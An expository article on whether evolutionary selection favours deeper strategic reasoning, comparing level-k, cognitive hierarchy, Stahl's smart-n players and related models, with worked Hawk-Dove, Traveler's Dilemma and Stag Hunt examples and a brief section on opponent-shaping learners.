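# Evolutionary stability of strategic sophistication and deeper learning awareness

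## Levels of reasoning and how selection acts on them

Evolutionary game theory studies how a population changes when its members interact and the more successful ones multiply or attract imitators. Its classic models deal with fixed habits, such as an animal always fighting over food or always giving way. A smaller literature compares players who act by habit, players who work out what others will do, and players who also work out how others reason or learn. Economists, students of animal behaviour and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have tried to establish which of these players survive under this kind of selection.

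Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, starts from estimates that most people in laboratory games reason only one or two steps about the other players and that three or more steps are very rare. If understanding were always an advantage, one might expect selection to push it as far as brains or computers allow. Mohlin asks why evolution would have left people at these low levels, and why it left them so unequal.

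### Games and best responses

In game theory, a game is any situation where each player's earnings depend on the others' choices as well as their own. In Hawk-Dove, a standard example, two animals meet over food, and each either fights for it (Hawk) or gives way (Dove). Two Doves share the food and earn 1 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes all the food and earns 2, while the Dove earns 0. Two Hawks injure each other. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) uses these payoffs and lets the payoff from a fight be any negative number. The table below sets it at −2 and lists what the row player earns.

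| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given a player's belief about what the others will do. A player who is sure the other will play Hawk should play Dove, which earns 0 rather than −2, and a player who is sure the other will play Dove should play Hawk. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to play either should play Dove, which earns 0.5 on average, while Hawk earns 0.

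In a Nash equilibrium every player's action is a best response to what the others actually do. Hawk-Dove has two equilibria in which each player takes a fixed action, one playing Hawk and the other Dove. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, separate two requirements of equilibrium, that players choose rationally given their beliefs and that those beliefs are correct, and drop the second. Their leading example is a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, but the average pick in real groups is between 20 and 35 and drifts towards 0 only if they play repeatedly.

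### Levels of reasoning

When two people try to predict each other's reasoning, there is no obvious point at which to stop. Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, illustrated this in 1928 with a Sherlock Holmes story that *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2024) quotes at length. Holmes takes the train for Dover, pursued by Moriarty. He expects Moriarty to overtake him on a faster train, so he gets off at a station on the way. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and gone to that station, and a cleverer Holmes, foreseeing that in turn, would have stayed on the train.

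The level-k model ends the regress by giving each player a fixed number of reasoning steps. A level-0 player does not reason, and modellers usually assume it chooses at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy variant, each player best-responds to a mixture of all lower levels in their true proportions, still ignoring anyone at the same level or above. A player's strategic sophistication is the number of steps that player carries out. It overlaps with what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, preferences or intentions to others.

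The Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, illustrates these steps of reasoning. An airline has lost two travellers' identical antiques, and each traveller separately names a sum as compensation. If the sums are equal, both receive that sum. Otherwise both receive the lower sum, plus a small bonus for the lower claimant and minus an equal penalty for the higher one. Claims run from 2 to 100 in the version that Adam Brandenburger restates in a letter to Scientific American's *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory* (2007). Mohlin lets them run up to 200, with a bonus and penalty of 2.

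If both travellers claim 200, either could claim 199 instead and collect 201. Undercutting pays in the same way at every common claim except the lowest, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2. According to VeconLab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game*, an introduction to the classroom version, this holds whatever the size of the bonus.

A level-1 player gets nowhere near 2. Suppose the other's claim is equally likely to be any whole number from 2 to 200, and consider raising one's own claim from *s* to *s* + 1. The raise gains 1 against each of the 199 − *s* claims above *s* + 1. It loses 1 if the other claims exactly *s* + 1, because a bonus turns into a tie, and it loses 2 if the other claims *s*, because a tie turns into a penalty. Against lower claims it changes nothing. The net effect has the sign of 196 − *s*, so raising pays until the claim reaches 196. (Claims of 196 and 197 then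 tie exactly, and Mohlin assigns level 1 the lower.)

A level-2 player who expects 196 claims 195 and collects 197. Level 3 claims 194, and level *k* claims 197 − *k*, so reaching the equilibrium takes 195 steps of reasoning. In the cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 player's claim depends on the mix of lower-level players they expect. One who believed that almost all the others choose at random would also claim 196. Mohlin leaves the switching point vague, but the payoffs imply that 195 becomes the better claim once level-1 players make up more than one in 200 of the lower levels.

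Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models both describe first encounters with a game rather well. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* cites several studies in which they often predict people's initial responses better than equilibrium does. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits data from many games. They also pointed out that beliefs become less accurate as *k* rises under level-k, because a level-10 player assumes everyone else is level 9, but more accurate under the cognitive hierarchy. This matters for selection because at high enough levels of the cognitive hierarchy, players at neighbouring levels hold nearly the same beliefs, choose the same actions and earn the same payoffs, so another step of reasoning brings no advantage.

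Schipper and Zhou caution that nobody knows how level-k thinking relates to actual thought processes, and they would have preferred the name "level-k best response". They treat level 0 as existing only in the beliefs of level-1 players. This convention is harmless for explaining an experiment, but it matters in an evolutionary model, because random players who actually exist earn payoffs and may multiply.

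### The replicator equation

The standard description of selection is the replicator dynamics. Write *x* for a type's share of the population, π for what that type earns on average against the population as it stands, and π̄ for the average over everybody. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *x* (π − π̄)

A type grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that large populations follow the same equation when their members imitate whoever does best, so the growth need not come from births and deaths.

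In a population of 10% Hawks and 90% Doves, with the payoffs in the table, a Hawk earns an average of 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.6 and a Dove earns 0.9, so the population average is 0.97. Over one unit of time, the Hawks' share rises by 0.1 × (1.6 − 0.97) = 0.063, to 16.3%. Hawks then meet each other more often, so their payoff falls to 1.348. Doves earn 0.837 and the population average is 0.920, so the Hawks' share rises by 0.163 × 0.428, or about 0.07, to 23.3%. The growth stops when Hawks make up a third of the population, because both types then earn two-thirds. If Hawks start at 60%, their share falls towards the same third.

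A type invades when it grows from a small share because it earns more than the residents. A strategy, or a mix of types, is evolutionarily stable if a small group of newcomers cannot displace it. Formally, no newcomer may earn more against the resident strategy than that strategy earns against itself, and if a newcomer ties, the resident must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. Playing Hawk one-third of the time meets both conditions. Every newcomer earns the same against this strategy as the strategy earns against itself, but the resident earns −2/3 against a pure Hawk, which earns −2 against another Hawk, and 4/3 against a pure Dove, which earns 1 against another Dove.

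### From payoffs between actions to payoffs between types

In the models that concern us here, offspring or imitators do not take over an action. They take over a way of reasoning, or a way of learning, and the action follows from it. The table of the game therefore cannot go straight into the replicator equation. Mohlin's name for the intermediate construction is the "cognitive game". One fixes the shares of the types, works out what each type believes and hence what it does, and averages its earnings over everyone it might meet. For the Traveler's Dilemma under level-k the result, in expected payoffs to the row type, is this:

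| | Against level 0 | Against level 1 | Against level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 67.8 | 102.9 | 102.8 |
| Level 1 | 99.0 | 196 | 193 |
| Level 2 | 99.0 | 197 | 195 |

The first step of reasoning raises a player's payoff by about 31 against players who choose at random. The second step adds 1 or 2, and only against players who themselves reason, but it always adds something once level 1 is present. In a population of only levels 1 and 2, a level-2 player earns between 1 and 2 more than a level-1 player at every possible mix, and a 10% share of level 2 grows to 39% after two units of time. Level 2 eventually takes over completely, which lowers everyone's payoff from 196 to 195. If level 3 then appears, it invades in turn.

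In Hawk-Dove, by contrast, the levels alternate between two actions. Level 1 best-responds to a player who chooses by coin toss, so it plays Dove. Level 2 plays Hawk, level 3 plays Dove, and the pattern repeats. The sequence of numbers above also applies here, with "level 2" in place of "Hawk" and "level 1" in place of "Dove", and it ends with a third of the population at level 2. A level-3 player would act exactly as a level-1 player does but use two more steps of reasoning.

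Applying selection to types instead of actions adds two complications. Under the cognitive hierarchy, a type's behaviour depends on the shares of the types below it, so the payoff table changes as selection shifts those shares. Mohlin also assumes that individuals face a mixture of games and keep the same level in every game, so selection acts on each level's weighted average payoff across all of them.

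It is less clear whether people keep the same level for life. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, had 394 students play 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas each. In a single round of this game, defecting always earns a player more, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The students chose a whole strategy at the start of each repeated game and, in the first and last games, reported what strategies they expected from others. These beliefs were needed to tell the levels apart, because a student who always defects may be level 1 if she expects others to choose at random, or level 2 if she expects them to always defect. A substantial fraction of the students fitted one of these two levels. Students with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to be level 2, which is consistent with a stable trait. However,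 students were also more likely to be classified as level 2 in the last game than in the first, which is harder to reconcile with a stable trait.

### Two ladders

Every player so far has tried to predict what others will choose, but a player can also reason about how others may be learning. A learning rule is the procedure by which an agent changes its policy (its way of choosing actions) with experience. A naive learner improves its own payoff while treating the other agent as fixed. A learning-aware agent takes into account how its own behaviour changes what the other learns. Using this to steer the other's learning in one's own favour is called opponent shaping, and an agent that does it is a shaper.

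Suppose two animals play Hawk-Dove many times, and one is a naive learner who currently plays Hawk 60% of the time. The best response to that is Dove, which earns 0.4 a round, compared with −0.4 for Hawk. But a learner who keeps meeting Dove learns that Hawk earns more and ends up always playing it, so the Dove player then earns 0. A shaper plays Hawk from the start. It loses 0.4 a round at first, but the learner finds that against Hawk, fighting earns −2 and yielding earns 0. Once the learner yields every time, the shaper earns 2 a round. Two shapers will fight round after round, each waiting for the other to learn.

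That last case is why the second ladder has more than one rung. Each rung is an order of learning awareness. A first-order learner assumes the other is a naive learner, a second-order learner assumes the other is first-order, and so on. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), the first widely used gradient method for shaping, is first-order.

Levels of reasoning and orders of shaping are easy to confuse because on both scales a player assumes that the other is one level lower. A player's level on one scale is a poor guide to its level on the other. A level-5 claimant in the Traveler's Dilemma may have no idea that today's claim affects what the other traveller will claim tomorrow. A first-order shaper needs to know how the other's behaviour responds to experience, but need not attribute beliefs to it. Better prediction can raise a player's payoff in a single meeting, while shaping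 requires a sacrifice now for a later benefit, which the shaper receives only if it is still around. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 learning agents who met a random partner at every step. In a population that large, whatever an agent teaches its partner mostly benefits the partner's later opponents.

Selection can act on levels of learning awareness as it does on levels of reasoning. In the simulations by Bouteiller and colleagues, each agent keeps the same learning rule throughout while its policy changes at every step. To find out which rule would spread, one can let the rules play and learn against each other, record each rule's average payoff, and put those averages into the replicator equation.

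For both reasoning about choices and awareness of learning, does selection keep pushing a population to higher levels without end, stop at some level, or maintain several levels together? For reasoning about choices, the answer differs even between the small examples above. Selection drives the population upwards in the Traveler's Dilemma but keeps two levels in balance in Hawk-Dove. *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin 2012, published version) concludes that lower types survive alongside higher ones under plausible conditions.

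Selection can also limit the depth of reasoning. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, let reasoning depth evolve in a game where two players take turns either to pass a growing pot or to end the game with the larger share of it. Levels 4 and 5 died out under strong selection, even though the model put no fitness penalty on deeper reasoning. This happened because, unlike in the examples above, each step of reasoning contains some error, and every further step amplifies the errors before it. With little error, levels 1 to 3 persisted and level 2 was the most common. With more error and weaker selection, the population settled at about 60% level-1 players with a bias towards hoping for larger later gains, and 40% who did not reason about the other player at all.

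## Stahl's dumb and smart players

Before the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models existed, Dale Stahl studied which players in a hierarchy of reasoners would survive evolution. Game theorists at the time usually assumed that players are "super-intelligent", meaning that they can follow everybody's reasoning and even know which equilibrium the others have in mind. In *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (1991), Stahl looked for an evolutionary justification for this assumption. If smarter players multiplied faster, super-intelligent players would fill the population, and theorists could go on assuming them. He concluded that this was wishful thinking. The discussion paper became a journal article, *Evolution of Smartn Players*, in 1993.

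Earlier evolutionary models could not settle whether selection favors strategic sophistication. The spread of a strategy can be read as intelligent players switching to whatever works better, but then all players switch in the same way, so selection never acts on the ability to switch. In Stahl's model, players inherit their way of reasoning.

### Who the players are

Each action in the game has a type of dumb player who always takes it, so Hawk-Dove has dumb Hawks and dumb Doves. Unlike a level-0 player, a dumb player may happen to be born with the right action, and much of what follows depends on this difference.

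A smart-1 player knows the game, the share of dumb players in the population and what those dumb players do. He assumes nothing about anyone else. He therefore keeps on his list every action that is a best response to some belief consistent with what he knows, and discards the rest. A smart-2 player also knows how many smart-1 players there are and what they choose, and he takes it that everybody smarter than that will stick to actions on the smart-1 list. This usually leaves him with a shorter list. In general, a smart-*n* player considers every belief of the form

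*q* = *s*₀*p*₀ + *s*₁*p*₁ + … + *s*ₙ₋₁*p*ₙ₋₁ + (1 − *s*₀ − *s*₁ − … − *s*ₙ₋₁) *r*

Here *s*₀ is the share of dumb players, *s*₁ the share of smart-1 players, and so on. Each *p* is the mix of actions that players at that level actually choose, and *r* can be any mix of the actions on the list one level down. Stahl calls the actions on the smart-*n* list *n*-level rationalizable. The term comes from the concept of rationalizability, which Bernheim and Pearce published in 1984. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated deletion of actions that are never a best response to those that remain.

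Unlike a level-*k* player, a smart-*n* player recognizes that others may be as clever as he is. He knows how many players are at or above his level, but all he knows about their choices is that they will be on the list.

Each smart player also inherits a strict ranking of all the actions, unrelated to their payoffs. When his list contains several actions, he takes the highest-ranked one. Stahl used this ranking instead of a random pick so that selection could act on this choice too.

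Hawk-Dove with the payoffs above illustrates the procedure. Dove is better whenever more than a third of the population plays Hawk. The population starts as follows.

| Type | Plays | Share at the start | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumb Hawk | Hawk | 20% | 16.7% |
| Dumb Dove | Dove | 30% | 33.3% |
| Smart-1, ranks Hawk first | Hawk | 20% | 16.7% |
| Smart-1, ranks Dove first | Dove | 10% | 11.1% |
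| Smart-2 | Dove | 20% | 22.2% |

A smart-1 player can be sure only that 20% of the population plays Hawk. Half the population is smart, and if all of them played Hawk, the total would be 70%. Either action could be right, so the smart-1 players follow their rankings and split. A smart-2 player also knows that smart-1 players who choose Hawk make up another 20% of the population. That brings the total to at least 40%, so only Dove could be right.

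With 40% Hawks, a Hawk earns 0.4 on average and a Dove earns 0.6. The smart-2 players therefore do best. Smart-1 players average 0.47, less than the dumb players' 0.52, because two-thirds of the smart-1 players wrongly ranked Hawk first.

### How the types grow

Stahl takes the replicator equation in steps, one period at a time. With *y* for a type's share and the payoffs written as before, the share in the next period is

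*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) [1 + ν (π − π̄)]

The number ν sets the step size. Stahl chose steps over continuous time because a whole block of smart players may change behaviour at once when an action joins or leaves a list, and a smooth differential equation is poorly suited to such jumps. He was interested mainly in small ν, since large steps make a population overshoot. He also required every type, up to some top level of smartness, to be present at the start, because a type that is absent can never appear later.

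In the Hawk-Dove example, the population moves to the usual equilibrium of one-third Hawks, and the table's last column gives each type's share at that point. By then the smart-2 players have gained about two percentage points from their insight, and they gain no more afterward. Dumb players still make up half the population, as they did at the start.

### Why bad actions disappear

Stahl first shows that all non-rationalizable actions die out. Smart players contribute by not taking these actions, but the result holds without them, and the proof concerns the dumb players.

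If an action A is never a best response, some other action, or some mixture of actions, always earns more than A whatever the population is doing. Suppose an even mixture of B and C does. Either B or C may earn less than A in a given period, but the average of their payoffs always exceeds A's by at least some fixed amount. Growth rates follow payoffs, so the average growth rate of dumb B-players and dumb C-players always exceeds that of dumb A-players. Stahl tracks the ratio of the A-players' share to the geometric mean of the other two shares (for an uneven mixture, a weighted geometric mean). This ratio shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every period, so it goes to zero. Since no share can exceed 1, the A-players' share must also go to zero.

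Once A is rare, an action that was worth taking only against A consistently underperforms and dies out for the same reason. The population therefore goes through the same successive rounds of deletion that a theorist carries out on paper, even if nobody in it reasons.

The proof relies on small steps. Averaging growth rates introduces little error when each is a fraction of a percent, but a group that grows by 50% and then shrinks by 50% ends at 75% of its original size. If their shares swing widely enough, B and C can lose more from the swings than they gain from their better average payoff.

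### "Being right is just as good as being smart"

When a game has only one rationalizable action, such as a claim of 2 in the Traveler's Dilemma, dumb players who take any other action die out. Dumb players who take that action survive, as do smart players of every level, because they all end up doing the same thing and growing at the same rate. Stahl summarizes the result as "being right is just as good as being smart".

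Stahl's proof has all smart players adopt the surviving action after a finite time, which seems too quick for games that need several rounds of deletion. A smart-1 player assumes nothing about the other smart players, so he may keep an action on his list that does well only against an action nobody plays any more. If he ranks that action first, he will keep playing it until his type has died out. The conclusion still holds, because other smart-1 players rank the surviving action first and do as well as the dumb players who always play it.

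In a Prisoner's Dilemma, one round of deletion removes cooperation because defecting earns more against any opponent, so smart players of every level defect. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. The population starts with 40% dumb cooperators, 30% dumb defectors and 30% smart players. In the first period a cooperator averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, a defector averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, and the population averages 2.04. With ν = 0.1, the cooperators' share is multiplied by 1 + 0.1 × (1.2 − 2.04) = 0.916 and falls to 36.6%. The shares of dumb defectors and smart players are each multiplied by 1.056 and rise to 31.7%.

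Cooperators fall to about 5% of the population after twenty periods and 0.2% after fifty. The dumb defectors and the smart players earn the same in every period, so selection preserves the initial ratio between them. Here they start with equal shares, and each group ends with half the population. Had they started at 40% and 20%, they would have ended at two-thirds and one-third.

Even a slight payoff loss from reasoning therefore puts smart players at a disadvantage. Suppose reasoning lowers a smart player's payoff by 0.1 each period. In the first period he gets 2.5, while the dumb defector gets 2.6. The gap never closes, because the two always take the same action. With ν = 0.1, the ratio of smart players to dumb defectors falls by about 1% each period and halves roughly every 70 periods. Smart players make up less than 1% of the population after about 460 periods. A loss of 0.01 would have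 the same result but take ten times as long.

Stahl introduced such maintenance costs himself, but for a more limited purpose. He supposed that the cost rises with each level and eventually exceeds the highest payoff in the game. Players above some level must then shrink as a share of the population whatever they do, so there is a limit to how smart surviving players can be. He did not claim that every such cost eliminates all smart players in every game. Where play keeps changing, a player who anticipates the changes might earn enough to offset the cost.

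### When play settles and when it does not

Most games leave more than one action rationalizable, and for these Stahl distinguishes populations whose behaviour settles down from those whose behaviour does not.

If the mix of actions settles, it settles on a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise some action would keep earning more than the average by a fixed margin, the dumb players who always take it would keep multiplying, and the mix would not have settled. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, credits John Nachbar with first proving this, in 1990, for ordinary replicator dynamics. Weibull adds that the result also holds under the weaker condition that, whenever some actions earn more than average, at least one of them is spreading.

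Once play has settled, no level of smartness can gain on another. Any action that is a best response to the settled mix is on the list at every level, and at every level some players rank it first. Those players earn at least the average, so their share does not shrink, and they grow at the same rate as the dumb players born with that action. Every level therefore keeps a positive share of the population, and none takes over. This argument depends entirely on the inherited rankings, because a smart-3 player survives when his ranking happens to suit the equilibrium, just as a dumb player survives when his habit does.

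Smart players do not move a population away from a strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing action. If nearly everyone already takes the equilibrium action, selection leads the rest to take it too. But Stahl warned that smart players may narrow the range of starting points from which the population reaches the equilibrium, because a sudden change in their lists can lead it elsewhere.

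Smarter players can therefore win outright only in a population whose behaviour never settles. Stahl shows that even there they cannot eliminate the dumb players, provided that smartness has a top level. Suppose the dumb players vanished. The smart-1 players' knowledge about dumb players would then matter less and less, and their list would stop changing. Each smart-1 player would then always take the listed action he ranks highest, and so would grow exactly as fast as the dumb player with that action. Since the dumb players' share would be going to zero, the smart-1 players' share would too. The smart-2 players' list would then stop changing as well, and the same argument would apply at each level up to the top. All shares would go to zero, which is impossible because they must add up to 1. This proves only that the dumb players' share returns above some positive level again and again, however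 low it may dip in between.

### What Stahl left open

That contradiction requires a highest level of smartness. Without one, the dumb, the smart-1, the smart-2 and each further level could all eventually dwindle as the population moved up the hierarchy forever. Stahl could neither prove nor exclude this. He observed that it would vindicate traditional game theory, since a "transcendentally smart" player would come to dominate, but in an odd way, because the behaviour of such players would never settle into an equilibrium.

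He also could not say whether a level of smart players can be driven out altogether when play does not settle, because the lists can change suddenly. Suppose that in Hawk-Dove, 33% of the population are dumb or smart-1 players who play Hawk, and 20% are smart-2 players who all rank Hawk first. Hawk is now on the smart-2 list, because it would be the better action if the other smart-2 players chose Dove. The smart-2 players cannot predict one another, so they all choose Hawk. The Hawks' share jumps to 53%, where a Hawk earns −0.12 and a Dove 0.47. Repeated losses of this sort might wipe out a level, or the good periods might always make up for them.

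### Optimizers that fail to drive out a bad action

Three other papers from the same years mix players who act out of habit with players who reason, and each changes a different part of the set-up. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, by Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer (1992), changes what the offspring inherit. Its game is rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 2.35 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss, plus a fourth action, D. D earns 1.1 against each of the other three and 0 against itself, while each of the others earns 0.1 against D. D is never a best response, because choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability always earns more than D does, with about 1.117 against any of those three and 0.1 against D.

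In their first example everybody inherits one fixed action, and D survives from almost every starting point. The shares of rock, paper and scissors rise and fall in widening cycles, until at any moment one of the three has nearly disappeared. The average payoff in the population is then at most 1.0875, because the players mostly tie, so D spreads by earning 1.1. Some other action would always do even better, but hardly anyone is playing it. If players can inherit mixed strategies, some inherit a mixture close to the one that beats D, and D disappears.

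Stahl finds that non-rationalizable actions die out even in populations without smart players. D survives in Dekel and Scotchmer's example because the population changes in larger steps than Stahl's result allows. Their players multiply in proportion to their payoff divided by the average, which corresponds to a ν of nearly 1 in Stahl's equation. The swings in rock, paper and scissors are then large enough to outweigh the 0.017 by which the mixture beats D. Samuelson and Zhang showed that in continuous time never-best responses vanish even if players inherit only single actions.

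In their second example, which is harder to dismiss, the population contains only D-players and optimizers, who play the best response to what everyone did last period. The optimizers all reason alike, so they choose the same action, tie with each other and move on together to the next one. If half the population plays D, a D-player earns 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, and an optimizer earns 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. D-players earn more than optimizers when they are scarcer and less when they are more common, so the two groups persist in equal numbers. Shortening the periods does not change this result.

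Stahl's proof relies on dumb players who take each of the actions in the mixture that beats D, and these seem to be what this population is missing. The proof works whatever the rest of the population does, so a few dumb rock-, paper- and scissors-players would eliminate D if growth per period is small. The optimizers cannot eliminate D because they all take the same action in any given period.

### Optimizers with correct beliefs

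Banerjee and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*, replaced the hierarchy with players who have fixed actions and optimizers whose beliefs are correct. In one version the optimizer knows his opponent's strategy, and in another he knows only the mix of strategies in the population.

An optimizer who knows the population's mix of actions, and whose payoff isn't reduced by knowing it, never earns less than a player with a fixed action, because he chooses whichever action earns most. Stahl's smart-1 players have no such guarantee, as the Hawk-Dove example showed. Once play settles, though, players born with the right action earn as much as the optimizer. Knowing the individual opponent is a more doubtful advantage. An optimizer who sees that he has met a dumb Hawk plays Dove and earns 0, while the Hawk earns 2.

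Stahl knew an earlier version of this work, in which the smart players play a Nash equilibrium among themselves given what the dumb players do, and he rejected the approach. When there are several equilibria, it assumes that the smart players have somehow coordinated on one, but a theory of intelligent play should explain how they do so. Even when there is only one equilibrium, rationality alone does not guarantee that they will play it. If all the smart players know that they are all rational, they will choose only rationalizable actions, but in some games every action is rationalizable.

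### Where the discarded probability goes

In Johan Stennek's model, a player of type *d* believes that everyone else is of type *d* − 1 and takes only actions that survive *d* rounds of deleting dominated actions (an action is dominated if another earns more whatever the other players do). The player's type does not determine which of the surviving actions he takes. In *The Survival Value of Assuming Others to be Rational*, Stennek (2000) found that rationality survives if and only if this choice follows what he calls the attraction principle, which requires a player who gives up a dominated action to shift its probability to the actions that dominate it and leave the probabilities of all other actions unchanged.

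For example, suppose that an unreasoning player chooses A, B and C with equal probability, and that B dominates A. Against the current population, A earns 2, B earns 3 and C earns 0, so this player averages 1.67. A rational player who moves all of A's probability to B averages 2, and the move would raise his payoff against any population because B always earns more than A. A rational player who instead splits A's probability evenly between B and C averages 1.5, which is less than the unreasoning player earns.

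The same thing can happen to Stahl's smart players. One who ranks A first and C second will drop A and play C. Every level of smart player still survives in Stahl's population because it also contains players who rank B second, and selection can favor the better rankings. Stennek's condition, by contrast, applies to the reasoning procedure itself, which has to lead its users to the right action.

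Mohlin raises three objections to the models of Stahl, Banerjee and Weibull, and Stennek. First, their rankings and built-in actions confuse the question of how people came to optimize with the question of how they came to model other minds. Second, these types of player have none of the experimental support that level-k has. Third, he questions the principle that being right is as good as being smart, because the population in these models plays one game for ever, so a player born with the right action for that game benefits from it indefinitely. Stahl himself conjectured that a varying mix of games would favour smart players, but only as long as dumb players could not inherit a separate habit for each game.

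## Which games keep low levels alive

In Mohlin's own model, no one has the advantage of being born with the right action, because individuals inherit a level of reasoning and apply it to games they have never played. His 2009 draft uses the cognitive hierarchy model, while the 2010 and 2012 versions use level-k and add a model of learning from past play. Mohlin says all but one of the draft's results also hold for level-k.

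The population starts with players at every level from 0 to a top level. Players cannot see their opponents' levels, and there is no penalty for reasoning. Mohlin examines which levels survive in each game separately.

### Coordination games

In a coordination game such as the Stag Hunt, each action is the best response to itself. Two hunters who both go after a stag earn 4 each, one who goes after a stag alone earns 0, and one who goes after a hare earns 3 whatever the other does.

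A level-1 player expects the other player to choose by coin toss, so it expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and hunts hares. A level-2 player expects a mixture of coin-tossers and hare hunters, which makes the hare even more attractive, and every higher level also hunts hares. Level 0 earns less than the other levels and dies out. Levels 1 and above all earn the same, so their shares relative to one another never change. If levels 0 to 3 start at 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, levels 1 to 3 end at about 56%, 33% and 11%.

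Deeper reasoning does not help players reach the better outcome of 4 each, because each level builds on what level 1 does. It does not hurt them either, but if each step of reasoning lowered a player's payoff even slightly, only level 1 would eventually remain.

### Hawk-Dove

Under level-k, odd levels play Dove and even levels play Hawk. Under the cognitive hierarchy, a player's choice depends on the proportions of players at each lower level. With the payoffs used so far, a level-2 player chooses Hawk unless level-0 players outnumber level-1 players by more than two to one. She then expects more than a third of her opponents to play Hawk, so she chooses Dove.

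No population made up of a single level is stable. If everyone is at level 1, they all play Dove, and a level-2 newcomer who plays Hawk earns more. Level-0 players, who choose at random, can invade even the top level. Suppose that 99% of the population is at level 10 and 1% at level 0. A level-10 player ignores others at her own level, so she expects every opponent to toss a coin, and she plays Dove. Hawk then earns 1.98 and Dove 0.995, so a level-0 player averages about 1.49. Level-0 players increase until they make up two-thirds of the population.

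Selection stops once a third of all actions are Hawk, but many mixtures of levels produce that share. Levels 0, 1 and 2 could settle at 20%, 57% and 23%, or at 50%, 42% and 8%, depending on their starting shares. Mohlin's result therefore predicts how the population behaves and that several levels survive, but not how common each level is.

The prediction is more specific if the game has a third action that is always worse than Hawk and Dove. Level 0 takes this action a third of the time and dies out. With levels up to 3, the outcome then depends on the starting shares of levels 1 and 2. If level 2 starts out no more than half as common as level 1, level 1 ends at two-thirds of the population and plays Dove, while levels 2 and 3 share the remaining third and play Hawk. Otherwise, only level 2 plays Hawk, and it ends at one-third.

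### Machiavellian games

Mohlin calls a game Machiavellian if its actions can be ranked from naive to crafty so that the best response to each action is a craftier one, except that the craftiest action is the best response to itself. A player's payoff must also fall as their action moves further from the best response in either direction. The name comes from the hypothesis that primate intelligence grew out of social competition, which Mohlin illustrates with two chimpanzees, Belle and Rock, competing over hidden food. The Traveler's Dilemma is Machiavellian, with lower claims as the craftier actions.

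In these games, the top level always does at least as well as any other. A top-level player knows what everyone below her does, and her only mistake is to ignore other top-level players. When they are rare, the mistake hardly matters and her action is the best one. When they are common, a more sophisticated action would be better, but nobody takes it. Her action earns the most because it is the closest to that one among the actions in use.

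Selection therefore removes every level that cannot reason all the way to the equilibrium, as long as some level in the population can. In that case, selection in the Traveler's Dilemma with claims from 2 to 200 removes everyone below level 195. If no one in the population reasons that far, the highest level present takes over. Mohlin also considers a small version with claims from 0 to 7 and a bonus of 1.5, where levels 1, 2 and 3 claim 4, 3 and 2 under level-k. As level 3 replaces level 1, everyone's payoff falls from 4 to 2.

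Mohlin adds a type that always plays the Nash equilibrium and finds that it often cannot invade. In a population of level-3 players who claim 194 in the Traveler's Dilemma, a newcomer who claims 2 earns 4, while the residents earn 194 from each other. The newcomer would earn more than the residents only if they claimed 3. A population of equilibrium players is also stable, so which type prevails depends on which is there first.

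### A game in which random players survive

In the three-action game below, deleting dominated actions leads to the only equilibrium, but Mohlin finds that most of the population ends up choosing at random. The entries are the row player's payoffs.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Playing B a quarter of the time and C otherwise earns more than playing A against any opponent. Once we rule out A, C always earns more than B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both players to choose C, which earns them 1 each.

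A level-1 player assumes its opponent plays at random, so it expects 5/3 from A, 8/3 from B and 7/3 from C, and plays B. But when two level-1 players meet, both play B and earn nothing. A random player who meets a level-1 player averages (2 + 0 + 3)/3 = 5/3, so random players do better against level-1 players than level-1 players do against each other.

Suppose that every level above 0 plays B, and let *x* be the share of level 0. Call *g* the amount by which a random player out-earns a reasoner when the opponent is a reasoner, and *h* the amount by which a reasoner out-earns a random player when the opponent is random. (Mohlin's own letters, A and B, would clash with the names of the actions.) Level 0's overall advantage is then

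(1 − *x*) *g* − *x* *h*

Level 0 grows when this is positive and shrinks when it is negative, so its share settles at *x* = *g*/(*g* + *h*). Here *g* is 5/3 − 0 = 15/9, and *h* is 8/3 − 20/9 = 4/9, because a random player earns 20/9 on average against another random player. The share of level 0 is therefore 15/19, or about 79%. Everybody then earns 40/19 on average, or about 2.1, which is more than twice the equilibrium payoff.

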